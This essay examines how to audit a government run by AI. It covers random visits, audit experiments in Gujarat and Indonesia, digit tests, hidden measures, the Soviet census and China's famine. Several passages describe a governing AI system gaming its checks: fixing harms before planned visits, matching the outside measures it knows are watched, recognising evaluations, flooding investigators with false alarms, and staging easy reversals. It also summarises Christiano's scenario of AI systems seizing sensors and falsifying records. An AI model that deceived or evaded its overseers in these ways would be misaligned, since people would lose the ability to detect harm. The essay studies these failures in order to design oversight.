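The Chinese study measured unrest, not arrests or beatings, so it doesn't show whether facial recognition made the police more or less violent. But if the technology deterred protests, journalists would have fewer of them to report and Amnesty International would have fewer clashes to investigate. Its victims might include a woman who stayed at home because a camera had recognised her at an earlier march. She would not be on a list of detainees or in the death registry, and she might not think of herself as a victim.

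Purchases of surveillance technology are a better clue than events in such a place, because they show that a government is preparing to prevent protest even if nobody is protesting. Beraja and colleagues could track these purchases because China's finance ministry keeps a database of procurement contracts, from which they extracted almost three million. If an AI-run police force wrote its own software, its surveillance might not appear in procurement records.

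## Which checks still work when the system being checked knows about them?

An AI-run police force that could write its own surveillance software could also read research papers about itself. Officials who falsified air-quality readings or growth figures rarely seem to have prepared for someone comparing them with satellite data, but a capable AI system could run every published test on its own figures before releasing them.

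A check can still work on a system that knows about it if the system cannot predict where it will be applied, or if the easiest way to pass it is to stop doing harm.

### Visiting people at random

Random in-person audits rely on surprise. An auditor draws names by lot from the whole population and sends someone to see each person without notice. The visitor confirms that the person is alive and free, and asks what the state has done to them. If the state has gravely harmed a share *p* of the population, the chance that *n* visits find at least one victim is

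1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If one person in 1,000 is a victim, 3,000 visits have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If half the victims are in secret cells or too frightened to talk, visitors can detect only one victim per 2,000 people, and they need 6,000 visits for the same chance.

| Victims | Visits for a 95% chance of finding one | Visits if half the victims are out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 600 |
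| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 |

These numbers are the same for a country of 5 million people as for one of 500 million. Robodebt affected about 1.7% of Australians, so 175 random visits would probably have reached at least one of its victims, although the visitor would have needed to know enough to recognize that the debt was wrong. If each visit cost $300, which is an invented figure, 3,000 visits would cost $900,000. Almost any national government could afford that.

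Auditors can save effort by drawing more names from groups at high risk. A million detainees in Xinjiang would be about 1 in 1,400 of China's population but 1 in 25 of the region's. About 75 visits in Xinjiang would therefore be as likely to include a detainee as 4,200 spread across China. Visitors looking for a detained person would usually find them missing from home, so they need a strict rule for absences. If they replace an absent person with a neighbour, they will drop the people they are looking for. They should treat each absence as a possible case until someone has seen the person.

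If auditors make 3,000 visits and find no victims, they can be fairly confident that the state has gravely harmed fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the people they could reach. In a country of 50 million, there could still be almost 50,000 victims, as well as any among the people the auditors couldn't reach.

A system that learned in advance whom auditors planned to visit could repay a debt, release a prisoner or frighten a family before the visitor arrived. Auditors should therefore draw the names with dice or numbered balls, in front of witnesses, and start the visits the same day. They also need visitors who will report what they find.

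### How Gujarat got honest auditors

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to hire auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what would happen if factories no longer chose and paid their own auditors. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to new rules for two years.

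Under the new rules, a lottery assigned auditors to factories, and a central fund paid them a fixed fee. Engineers came back unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' earned more. The fee was high enough to pay for real measurements. Under the old rules, factories had paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably inventing their readings.

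Under the old rules, 29% of audit readings falsely put a factory within the legal limit, often just inside it. The new rules cut these false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad firms with good ones. Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations. Almost all of the cuts came from the dirtiest factories, which the regulator punished most severely. Honest reports probably changed these factories' behaviour because the regulator acted on them.

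Duflo and colleagues estimate the scheme's cost at about $1,300 per factory and, tentatively, its benefits at $7,300. They could not separate the effects of the lottery, the fee and the repeat visits because they introduced all three together. They also warn that the engineers might start colluding with the auditors if the scheme ran for longer, much as the private firms that ran China's air monitors did with city governments. An AI system that ran a whole country could offer a visitor far more than a factory owner could, including a promotion or a hospital bed for a parent.

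### Audits that officials expected

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government money. Normally a village had a 4% chance of a government audit. Olken arranged for randomly chosen villages to be told, before construction began, that they would certainly be audited. After the roads were finished, his engineers dug samples out of them and surveyed local prices and wages to estimate what each road had really cost.

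J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia* reports that the certainty of an audit reduced the share of spending that engineers couldn't account for from 27.7% to 19.2%, even though many people considered the audit agency corrupt. An audit cost about $335 and reduced theft by about $468 per village.

Nearly a fifth of the money still went missing in villages that knew the auditors were coming. The auditors found at least one violation in 90% of the villages they visited, but the violations were mostly in the paperwork, and the auditors rarely had enough evidence to prosecute anyone. Project officials also gave more of the jobs to their own relatives. Olken suggests that the officials may have replaced one form of corruption with another, which would make this a small case of optimised-away harm.

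He also gave some villages anonymous comment forms. Missing spending fell by five to nine percentage points when schools handed out the forms, though this result is statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. The forms had no effect when neighbourhood heads handed them out. The heads had apparently chosen people likely to comment favourably, since villagers who got their forms from the heads rated the projects higher even though more money was missing in those villages.

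Inviting more villagers to the meetings where officials explained their spending did little on average to reduce missing spending. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in a reanalysis also called *Monitoring Corruption*, found that involving villagers reduced it substantially, but only where no auditors were coming. They argue that people do less to monitor officials when a credible audit exists. If they are right, a national programme of random audits could discourage people who might otherwise complain, and complaints first brought the harm in Robodebt to light.

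### Every visit teaches the system something

More auditing is not always better. Chile bans the sale of hake, a popular fish, every September while it breeds. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, tested ways of enforcing the ban in street markets. They randomly varied how often inspectors came and how predictable their visits were. To see what vendors did when inspectors were absent, they sent people posing as shoppers to try to buy hake.

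Inspections on a predictable schedule became less effective over time because vendors learned to sell on other days. More surprisingly, frequent inspections worked less well than infrequent ones. The paper uses a model to explain why. In an example with invented numbers, a vendor earns 10 from selling hake, the fine is 40, and the vendor expects an inspection 30% of the time. Hiding the fish costs 2.

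| Vendor's choice | Expected profit |
|---|---|
| Sell openly | 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −2 |
| Hide the fish, when hiding works 20% of the time | 10 − 0.3 × 0.8 × 40 − 2 = −1.6 |
| Hide the fish, when hiding works 60% of the time | 10 − 0.3 × 0.4 × 40 − 2 = 3.2 |

At first the vendor obeys the law. But with each inspection the vendor learns a little more about what inspectors overlook, such as the coolers at the back of the stall, and eventually selling hidden fish becomes profitable. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak conclude that an inspector can do better by holding back some effort, even when inspections cost almost nothing. They also cite a scheme to penalise absent nurses that worked well at first but had no effect 18 months later, because health officials had undermined it.

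Each vendor learned mainly from inspections of their own stall. A single AI system that governed a country could learn from all 3,000 visits, so auditors would need to keep changing what they looked for. Auditors could also copy the shoppers by inventing people who apply for a benefit, report a police beating or appeal against a debt, and seeing how the system treats them. This would have caught Robodebt quickly. But an invented claimant needs a tax history and a birth certificate, and a system that holds all those records might recognise a forgery and treat that claimant unusually well.

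### Accounting for every person

If visitors draw names from the government's own population register, the system can hide its victims by deleting them from the register. Person-by-person accounting would expose such deletions. For everyone on last year's register, auditors must find a recent sighting, a death confirmed by a doctor, or a new address abroad, and they count anyone else as missing.

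Auditors need to match individual records, because a falsified register can still have the right total. Suppose a town starts the year with 100,000 people, 1,900 are born or move in, and 1,800 die or move away. The register should then contain 100,100 names. If police secretly take 100 people and a clerk replaces their names with 100 invented ones, the total will still be correct. Auditors who match individual records would find 100 missing people with no record of a death, departure or later sighting, and 100 new names with no record of a birth or earlier address.

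Each sighting has to come from someone who has met the person and does not work for the governing system, such as a dentist, an employer or a neighbour. Researchers used draft registrations to show that the 1940 American census had missed many Black men. But nobody has tried person-by-person accounting on a government that was forging its records.

A complete list of where everyone lives and who has seen them would be very useful to a police state. Police in Xinjiang used a platform that combined similar data to choose whom to detain. Auditors can avoid most of this danger by tracing a random sample of people instead. Tracing 3,000 people from a paper register printed before AI systems ran the government would give auditors a 95% chance of finding at least one disappearance if 1 in 1,000 people had disappeared. Children born since the printing would not be on the register, so auditors would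 have to sample them separately.

A system could still forge sightings. It could keep a prisoner's phone active, answer her messages and imitate her face on a video call, so only a meeting in person should count. This method also finds only people who have vanished. It would miss a man whom the state has wrongly ruined but who still lives at his old address, and a woman whom guards beat every week, if somebody sees her in her cell.

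### Gaps, digits and missing series

Visits are slow, so auditors also need quicker ways to decide where to send people. One is to watch the gap between an official figure and an independent one, such as reported growth and the growth implied by night lights. Even when both are measured honestly, they seldom agree exactly, but the gap should stay fairly steady, so a sudden change needs explaining. The comparison takes little work where satellites already collect the data. But a system that knew which outside measures people were watching could keep its figures in line with those and falsify others, as autocracies already do with the parts of GDP that foreigners cannot verify. It could also change what the outside instrument records, for example by lighting empty streets.

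Digit tests need no outside data. When counts are large and vary widely, each digit from 0 to 9 should appear in the last place about equally often, and people who make up figures are bad at imitating this. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) describes an experiment in which 458 students each wrote down 25 random digits, and 70% never repeated a digit. If that means never writing the same digit twice in a row, chance would produce it only about 8% of the time.

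Isaac applied a last-digit test to property crimes in three Los Angeles police districts during a trial of predictive policing software. He found two suspicious months in one district, one in another and none in the third. This is weak evidence of cheating, because the city's data contain about 15 crimes of all types a month for each small reporting area, and the last digits of such low counts may be uneven even if everyone is honest. The test also can't detect an officer who records a serious assault as a minor one. Isaac cites newspaper investigations that found more than 14,000 violent crimes downgraded in Los Angeles from 2005 onwards. An AI system could defeat the digit test with a random number generator.

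A government can also stop publishing a series. Suppose governments discontinue a particular series in 2% of years when they have nothing to hide and in 20% of years when it would embarrass them. If the chance of a hidden harm was 10% before the series stopped, it is 53% afterwards. Statistical offices also drop series to save money or replace them with better ones, so a sensible rule is to publish the old and new versions together for several years. A discontinued series is most useful as a warning about clumsy governments, which have been the most common kind so far, because a capable system could keep the series going with false numbers and would probably never trigger the warning.

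### Measures chosen after the fact

All of these checks weaken when the system knows exactly what auditors will look at. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, suggests keeping some measures secret, choosing others only after the results are in, and randomising how much each one counts. School exams already work like this, since pupils know the subject but not the questions.

Suppose auditors publish a list of 50 measures of how people are doing, and each December they pick five at random and investigate them thoroughly. A system that neglects one of the 50 has a 10% chance of discovery each year and a 65% chance over ten years. If it neglects ten, the chance in a single year is 69%. This random draw is much better at catching broad neglect than a single well-chosen abuse. It can't catch harm that none of the 50 measures covers, and a strong optimiser has an incentive to move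 harm there, so auditors also need some measures that are not on the list.

Measures don't stay secret, however. Manheim points out that people work out what evaluators are measuring from what they reward, so he thinks secret measures work best when evaluators use them once and then change them. Adding more measures doesn't help if the same trick defeats them all. Testing pupils in more subjects, for example, won't expose cheating if they cheat in every exam.

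An AI system may also notice that a test is under way. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and reduced the car's emissions until the test ended. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026) cites evidence that leading AI models can recognise evaluations without being programmed to. It argues that withholding test questions is only a temporary fix, and that regulators should study how their measures fail as well as replace them. For example, if scores on a published reading test rise by 20% while scores on a hidden one rise by 2%, the difference is a rough estimate of how much of the improvement is fake. The essay also proposes that every measure expire on a set date unless independent reviewers find that it still works.

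Secret measures conflict with public accountability. Manheim warns that they can seem unfair, reduce trust and give whoever chooses them an opportunity for corruption. The unfairness matters less here than in his examples, which mostly concern employees and researchers. People on benefits have a right to know the rules that decide their payments, but a governing AI system has no such right to know which of its results someone will check. The risk of corruption is more serious, because an auditor who picks the measure after seeing the results could make almost any government look good or bad.

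Most of that risk disappears if the procedure is public and only the choice of measures is secret. Manheim suggests fixing the method of randomisation in advance and giving the decision to an uninvolved third party. Auditors could seal the hidden measures in envelopes at the start of the year, leave copies with several rival organisations, and open them in public at the end. Voters would learn everything a year late, which seems a reasonable trade-off.

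### How many alarms would be false?

Any check sensitive enough to find rare harms will also raise many false alarms. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 is a victim, and visiting auditors recognise every victim but also wrongly record a grave harm for 1% of everyone else. In 3,000 visits they would record about 3 real cases and 30 false ones. Only about 9% of the harms they reported would be real, so a minister could reasonably call them unreliable.

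A second team should investigate the reports independently before anyone draws conclusions. If it confirms 90% of the real cases and 5% of the false ones, about four reports remain, and nearly two-thirds of them are real. That is enough to justify a court case or a search of the place where the victims say it happened. But the second team must gather its own evidence. If both teams rely on the same faulty record, they will make the same mistakes, and the second investigation will make people more confident in findings that are no more accurate.

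Statistical checks have the same problem. If auditors run 20 independent tests on a healthy society and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Auditors who stopped the government at every alarm would do real damage, and voters would soon abolish them. It makes more sense to use the tests to choose where some of the visitors go and to send the rest to places chosen at random, in case the system has learned to avoid triggering the tests. A system that is hiding something might also set off hundreds of false alarms on purpose, so that investigators run out of time or people start ignoring the alarms.

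### What if every sensor fails at once?

In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, Paul Christiano's 2021 scenario, people stop listening to warnings, and AI systems eventually seize the cameras and falsify the records. Early on, watchdogs explain real dangers and people respond. Later, AI auditors trained to be sceptical always report a problem but can't demonstrate it in terms humans understand. Other AI auditors always report that everything is fine. People can no longer tell real warnings from meaningless ones. By then they depend on a vast monitoring system "designed to make sure that there are never any reports of trouble", and machines have built its sensors and the network that carries their data.

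The possibility that a single cause could disable every check is a serious objection to relying on many layers of them. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that layered safeguards help only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. Suppose five safeguards each fail one time in ten. If they fail independently, all five fail together one time in 100,000. If there is also a 2% chance of something that disables them all, such as one AI system controlling all their data, the chance that all five fail rises to about 2%, which is 2,000 times higher.

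Digit tests and official series would be worthless in Christiano's scenario, because the AI systems that cause the harm also produce the numbers. Comparing official figures with satellite data would fail too if AI systems ran the satellites. Hidden measures would work only if people collected the data themselves, because AI systems that supplied the data could falsify it.

Random visits would remain the most effective check. A visitor can pick an address by rolling dice, talk to the resident in person and tell colleagues about it the next day, all without using a sensor that a machine built. Tracing names from an old paper register has much the same advantage. A system could still stop the visitors, but their colleagues would notice when they did not come back. Visits spread over the year could also reveal a sudden collapse quickly. At 3,000 visits a year, or about 58 a week, visitors would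 probably meet a victim within four days if the state began gravely harming a tenth of the population.

By then it might be too late to act. Visitors would do the most good in the years before a collapse, by finding smaller harms while courts and voters could still respond. Christiano thinks his scenario would be much less frightening if AI progress were slower, because people would have more time to solve these problems.

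Visits also work only for harms that a person can recognise. A visitor can see bruises, an empty bed or a house without heating. In Christiano's story, people take a factory apart and still can't tell what its machines are for. A visitor also can't tell by looking whether ministers could still overrule the system that drafts their decisions. Auditors would have to test that, for example by picking a few of its decisions at random each month, having a minister reverse them, and sending someone to check that the reversals took effect. A system that planned to refuse only once, over something important to it, would pass every test until then.

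## Who has to control the data?

A random visit does little good if the government can stop the visitor from publishing her findings or can simply ignore them. In 1937, Soviet statisticians counted the population fairly accurately, but the government suppressed the results.

### The census of 1937

In January 1934 Stalin told a Communist Party congress that the Soviet population had reached 168 million. His statisticians' estimate was about 160.5 million, and it showed the population falling during 1933, a year of famine. Tolts (2001), in *The Failure of Demographic Statistics*, cites the memoir of a Soviet statistician of the time. According to the memoir, Stalin added about 8 million himself and later told the head of the statistical administration that he knew which figure to give.

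The census of January 1937 found only 162 million people. Publishing that figure would have exposed the earlier claim as false, so the authorities kept the results secret for half a century. During the Great Terror of 1937 to 1939, they executed three successive heads of the statistical administration and arrested many of its staff. Von Geldern's *The Lost Census* quotes the official complaint against the census from *Pravda*: "crude violations of the principles of statistical science". A new census in 1939 found about 167.6 million people, but the government published a figure of 170.6 million.

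Time magazine reported in 1939 that the suppressed census and the missing statisticians had led people abroad to suspect that the population had fallen. It had in fact grown since 1926, but they were right to suspect that the government was hiding a disaster. Tolts puts the losses from forced collectivisation and the famine of 1932–33 at about 7 million people.

Later Soviet officials used subtler methods. In 1967 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev announced that life expectancy had reached 70 years. The usual two-year estimates were then about 69.3 and 69.4, which round to 69, so the statistical office instead published a four-year figure of 69.50, which rounds to 70. When infant mortality rose in the 1970s, the office stopped publishing the rate. For years its yearbook repeated a sentence saying that 3.2% of newborns died before the age of five.

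Even honest statisticians could not have counted everything, because in the 1930s nobody reported executions or the deaths of prisoners and exiles to their office.

### Exporting grain during a famine

Stalin knew the true figures, but in China's famine of 1959–61 the national leadership may not have. Mao Zedong promoted officials who were enthusiastic about the Great Leap Forward, his campaign for rapid industrialisation, and punished those who doubted it. Local officials competed to report extraordinary harvests. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) lists 22 provinces, all of which exaggerated their grain output in 1958, by between 13% (Jilin) and 308% (Shandong).

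Leaders in Beijing knew the reports were inflated but not by how much. The vice-premier in charge of agriculture marked them down but still guaranteed Mao at least 375 million tons of grain, when the real harvest was about 200 million.

In 1959, China's government expected a surplus and cut the area sown with grain by about a tenth. It also exported 4.16 million tons of grain, the most in any year of the 1950s and 1960s, while the harvest fell by 15%. About 4 million people died in the famine that year and 10 million the next, and nationwide relief began only in 1961. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61* found that food production in 1959 was almost three times what the population needed to survive, and that more people died in regions that produced more food per head. The paper's explanation is that central planners could not easily collect new information or respond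 to it.

To find out who knew about the famine, Fan and colleagues compared two flows of grain. Beijing decided how much grain left each province, while provincial officials decided how much to sell back to hungry villages. By 1959 officials were selling back more where the famine was worse, so they evidently knew. Beijing did not start favouring the worst-hit provinces until 1961.

A government that knew and did not care would have behaved the same way. Fan and colleagues reply that Mao depended on the peasants' support and reversed his policies in 1961. But they also mention that a few local officials reported shortages in 1959. The leadership told these officials to find a solution, and some months later the officials said they had. So the leadership had some warning and accepted the officials' reassurance.

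The Chinese government also had no second source of information about the harvest. It had closed the private grain markets, so rising prices could not reveal a shortage. Newspapers printed record harvests, and officials staged leaders' inspection tours of the countryside. In late 1960 Mao asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and report back. Like the random visitors in the previous section, they reached villages without going through the officials who had written the reports.

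### Do newspapers prevent famines?

Sen (1999), in *Democracy as a Universal Value*, claims that no independent democracy with a relatively free press has ever had a substantial famine. Governments can prevent famines fairly easily, for example by giving the poor paid work so they can buy food. He argues that a government that faces elections, opposition parties and independent newspapers "cannot help but make such an effort". India's last famine was in 1943, under British rule.

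Sen adds that people may not miss democracy's protection much while everything is going well. The headline figures in a good year also wouldn't show whether a country had that protection.

The best test of his mechanism is *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness* (Besley and Burgess, 2002), which compares 16 states within one democracy, India, from 1958 to 1992. When harvests fell or floods destroyed crops, state governments distributed more public food and disaster relief where newspaper circulation was higher and elections held politicians more accountable. States with many newspaper readers may differ in other ways, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment.

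Their model includes politicians who help people only to win re-election. Suppose (with invented numbers) that such a politician values holding office at 100, will organise relief only if she gains more than 5 from it, and becomes one percentage point more likely to win for every 1% of voters who learn about the relief. She does nothing if 3% of voters would learn about it, because she would gain only 3, but she acts if 10% would, because she would gain 10. If she is certain to win or lose, she gains nothing from relief and will not organise it, however many newspapers people read.

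An AI system that stays in charge whichever party wins is like a politician who is certain to win. If it helps people, it must do so for some reason other than winning elections.

Critics have proposed several counterexamples to Sen's claim. *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003) uses the Indian state of Bihar, which suffered a famine in 1966–67, when India had both elections and a free press. *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005), a blog essay, suggests Zimbabwe as a hard case. Zimbabwe's government harassed journalists, but the essay argues that newspapers would still have reported a famine and that voters could still have removed the president. People also died of hunger under elected governments in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005.

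Whether these cases refute Sen depends on how many deaths make a famine "substantial" and how free a "relatively free" press has to be. A defender could interpret those words to exclude almost any counterexample. But these cases barely weaken the more modest claim that a free press and real elections make mass starvation much less likely.

Slow harm is a more serious difficulty. In 1989 Jean Drèze and Sen himself calculated that India's ordinary death rate was so much higher than China's that the difference caused more deaths every eight years or so than China's famine had. Famines make news because they are sudden, but newspapers and voters can get used to everyday hunger. A government that wore down people's rights over twenty years might attract as little attention.

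### What autocrats learn from complaints

Some autocracies have been better informed than Mao's. The political scientist Martin Dimitrov, who has studied the records of communist governments, argues that they built elaborate ways of finding out what people thought. Citizens wrote to the authorities about bad housing and missing goods, and officials analysed the letters and passed confidential summaries upwards. In Bulgaria the party used complaints to gauge public opinion. A fall in their number was a bad sign, because it suggested that people no longer expected an answer.

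Peter Lorentzen, who models authoritarian politics, makes a similar case about China's press. In his model, a ruling party might let journalists expose corrupt local officials because the stories keep those officials in line. The party would allow less of this reporting when discontent is high, because news of more abuses could then help set off a revolt.

An autocrat can collect honest information from citizens' complaint letters and put some of it to good use, by repairing housing or sacking an official. The same letters show where opposition is forming. The government does not publish the totals, so the public cannot use them to judge it.

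The number of complaints also loses its value as an indicator once it becomes a target. Chinese local governments faced penalties when residents took their grievances to Beijing. Human Rights Watch reported in 2009 that some officials had petitioners abducted and held in secret "black jails". Fewer petitions then reached the capital, which someone reading the total could have mistaken for contentment.

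A government run by AI might know more about its people than any earlier government. It could read every complaint on the day it arrived, and it would not have to rely on bodyguards for news of a famine. But Sen's mechanism works only if voters also know about the harm, and they would not learn of it from a complaints system that reports only to the government.

### American statistics since 2025

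On 1 August 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Hours earlier the bureau had published weak job figures and cut its estimates for the previous two months by a combined 258,000 jobs. Trump said the figures were rigged but gave no evidence. The bureau routinely makes such revisions because some employers answer its survey late.

A year later the Commerce Department rewrote its scientific integrity policy. The department includes the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates GDP. The January 2025 version said findings must not be "suppressed, delayed, or altered for political purposes". NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* found that the new version, dated 19 August 2026, omits this language. The department did not respond to NPR's request for comment.

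The stated purpose of the Commerce Department's new text, *Scientific Integrity* (2026), is to keep the public's trust in government science. It carries out a presidential order of May 2025. According to Bergeson & Campbell's *President Signs EO to Restore Gold Standard for Science*, the order's stated aim is to make federally funded research transparent and rigorous and to base decisions on impartial evidence.

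The policy bans both political appointees and career staff from inventing figures or falsifying research. Falsification includes leaving out results so that the record misrepresents the research. But an appointee who holds back an accurate report until after an election has not obviously falsified anything.

The policy also affects who hears a complaint. The secretary of commerce chooses the integrity officer, who reports to the deputy secretary. Allegations against people who work directly under either of them go to the department's inspector general. Bureaus with their own procedures must report on their cases confidentially twice a year, so outsiders will not see the number of complaints.

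A separate federal regulation still protects the statistical agencies. It requires their parent departments to let them publish without anyone outside the agency clearing the content, as the American Statistical Association pointed out in 2025. Nancy Potok, a former deputy director of the Census Bureau, told NPR that the department could have written the regulation's principles into the policy but had moved away from the regulation instead.

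The day before the policy changed, the Census Bureau published an unsigned report about voting by noncitizens. NPR traced it to a team with ties to a think tank founded by officials from Trump's first administration. The economist Justin Wolfers, a leading critic of the new policy, said the report was wrong about nearly everything. But in *The Rules Changed. The Numbers Didn’t*, Wolfers (2026) saw "absolutely no evidence" that the government had faked any of the agencies' other figures, and he expects career statisticians to go on measuring the economy properly.

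His confidence depends on the staff, and a government can lose them. The American Statistical Association reported that in March 2025 the Education Department dismissed all but three employees of its statistics centre. The centre then missed the legal deadline for its main annual report.

If AI systems replaced the career statisticians, whoever could change the systems' instructions would have more power over the figures than the American president has today, because a president has to find people willing to falsify them.

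### Could people overrule an AI government?

Suppose one AI system runs a country's cameras and meters, the network that carries their readings, and the office that turns them into statistics. An honest system would produce excellent data, but nobody could tell whether it was honest. People outside the system therefore need to own some of the instruments and records. A university could run its own air monitors, and an opposition-run city could keep its own death register. They will probably need AI to analyse what they collect. If they rent it from the company that supplies the government, the same fault or the same instruction could affect both sets of figures.

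People also need to be able to complain to a human who can reverse the decision. A government can easily provide this only on paper. If ten staff each work eight hours a day and receive 2,000 appeals daily, each appeal gets 2.4 minutes, which is too little time to do much more than approve what the system recommends. Publishing the time spent on each appeal, and not just the number of appeals, would expose this problem. A reversal should also apply to everyone in the same position, which did not happen under Robodebt.

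A person whose appeal fails should be free to publish the details and to leave the country. Departures are useful evidence because other governments record the arrivals. West Germany had registered more than 2.5 million people arriving from East Germany by the time the East German government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. A government that stops people from leaving also suppresses this evidence against it. Departures would be weaker evidence if neighbouring countries used the same AI systems, since people might see no reason to move.

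The last safeguard is the ability to replace the system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that handing decisions to AI does not by itself permanently disempower people, because they may keep real decision rights, alternatives to the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A law that allows parliament to switch the system off is not enough if nobody else can then pay pensions. The government could test whether it can manage without the system by running one district that way for a month each year. If pensions arrived late, the government would learn how dependent it had become while it could still train more staff.

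In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) doubts that rights of complaint can last, because people need expertise and standing to use them and may lose both as AI takes over the work. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years if nobody intervenes. Procedures for contesting decisions, combined with guaranteed attention for high-impact problems, delay this to 25 to 35 years. These dates come from the model's assumptions, not from observing any government, so they are not forecasts. Sahoo proposes constitutionally protected budgets for institutions that prevent long-term problems. He would also require humans to deliberate over some important decisions even when that is slower, because the ability fades without use.

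### Can anyone measure human influence?

If governments could measure people's influence directly, they could publish it beside GDP. Kulveit and colleagues suggested tracking AI's share of the economy, counted separately from labour and capital. The website *Tracking AI Influence* was set up to gather indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and the state.

Such indicators measure how much work AI does, which may not show how much say people have. A country that gives AI 90% of its paperwork might be able to take it back within a month, while a country that gives AI only the army and the central bank might never regain control of either.

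*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* writes the problem as a gap:

*G* = *C*(AI) − *C*(control)

The first term stands for AI systems' ability to do things with serious consequences, and the second for people's ability to understand, monitor and stop those systems. Neither has an agreed unit, so nobody can subtract one from the other, and the paper treats the formula as shorthand. Even a widening gap would not prove that control had become inadequate, because the existing safeguards might be stronger than needed.

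Researchers could learn more by recording what happens when people try to use their influence. They could count how many human reversals the system carried out, how long a district took to restore services without it, and how many officials could still do the work themselves. Nobody has yet combined such records into an accepted measure of human influence.

Any of these numbers could also become a target. If a government offered its reversal rate as proof that humans were in charge, a system could make obvious mistakes in parking fines for officials to correct, while nobody changed its budget decisions. Humans could then have less say in a country where they reversed 5% of decisions than in one where they reversed 1%. People outside the system should therefore choose which decisions to challenge, including some very important ones.

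### Why a legal floor needs witnesses

A government could forbid an AI system to violate rights, instead of measuring rights and asking the system to improve the score. In the invented country with four attributes, such a rule left people better off than before.

Unlike a target, a *legal floor* of this kind does not allow improvements elsewhere to make up for a violation. Nozick thought rights should work this way. If the target is that 99.9% of arrests should be lawful, a state that makes 100,000 arrests can meet it with 100 unlawful ones, and can treat a better score next year as making up for them. But if the law forbids holding anyone without a judge's order, a single unlawful arrest breaches it, and no improvement elsewhere makes that arrest lawful.

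A floor is also easier to test in court. One prisoner with a lawyer can prove a breach without any national statistics. Proving that no breach has occurred is much harder, because someone would have to check every person's case.

If the only penalty for breaching a floor is a fine, a system can still gain by breaching it. Suppose a benefits system gains $1,000 towards its savings target each time it issues an unlawful debt, and the fine for each one discovered is $10,000. If courts discover 5% of the debts, the expected fine is $500 per debt and breaking the law is profitable, but at 20% the expected fine rises to $2,000 and exceeds the gain. A court order that halts the whole scheme is much harder to treat as an operating expense, but a judge can issue one only after learning about the breach.

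Programming minimum protections into the AI system would not remove the need for independent inspection. A system forbidden to detain people without a judge's order might classify a locked hostel as voluntary accommodation. Its records would then show no detentions. Someone has to visit the hostel, check whether the residents can leave, and be able to report to a court outside the system's control.

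The Soviet Union also had legal floors. Its constitution of December 1936 guaranteed citizens the inviolability of the person and freedom of the press. The government held a census a month later and then arrested the people who had organised it. No newspaper was free to call the arrests unconstitutional, and no court was independent enough to release the organisers.
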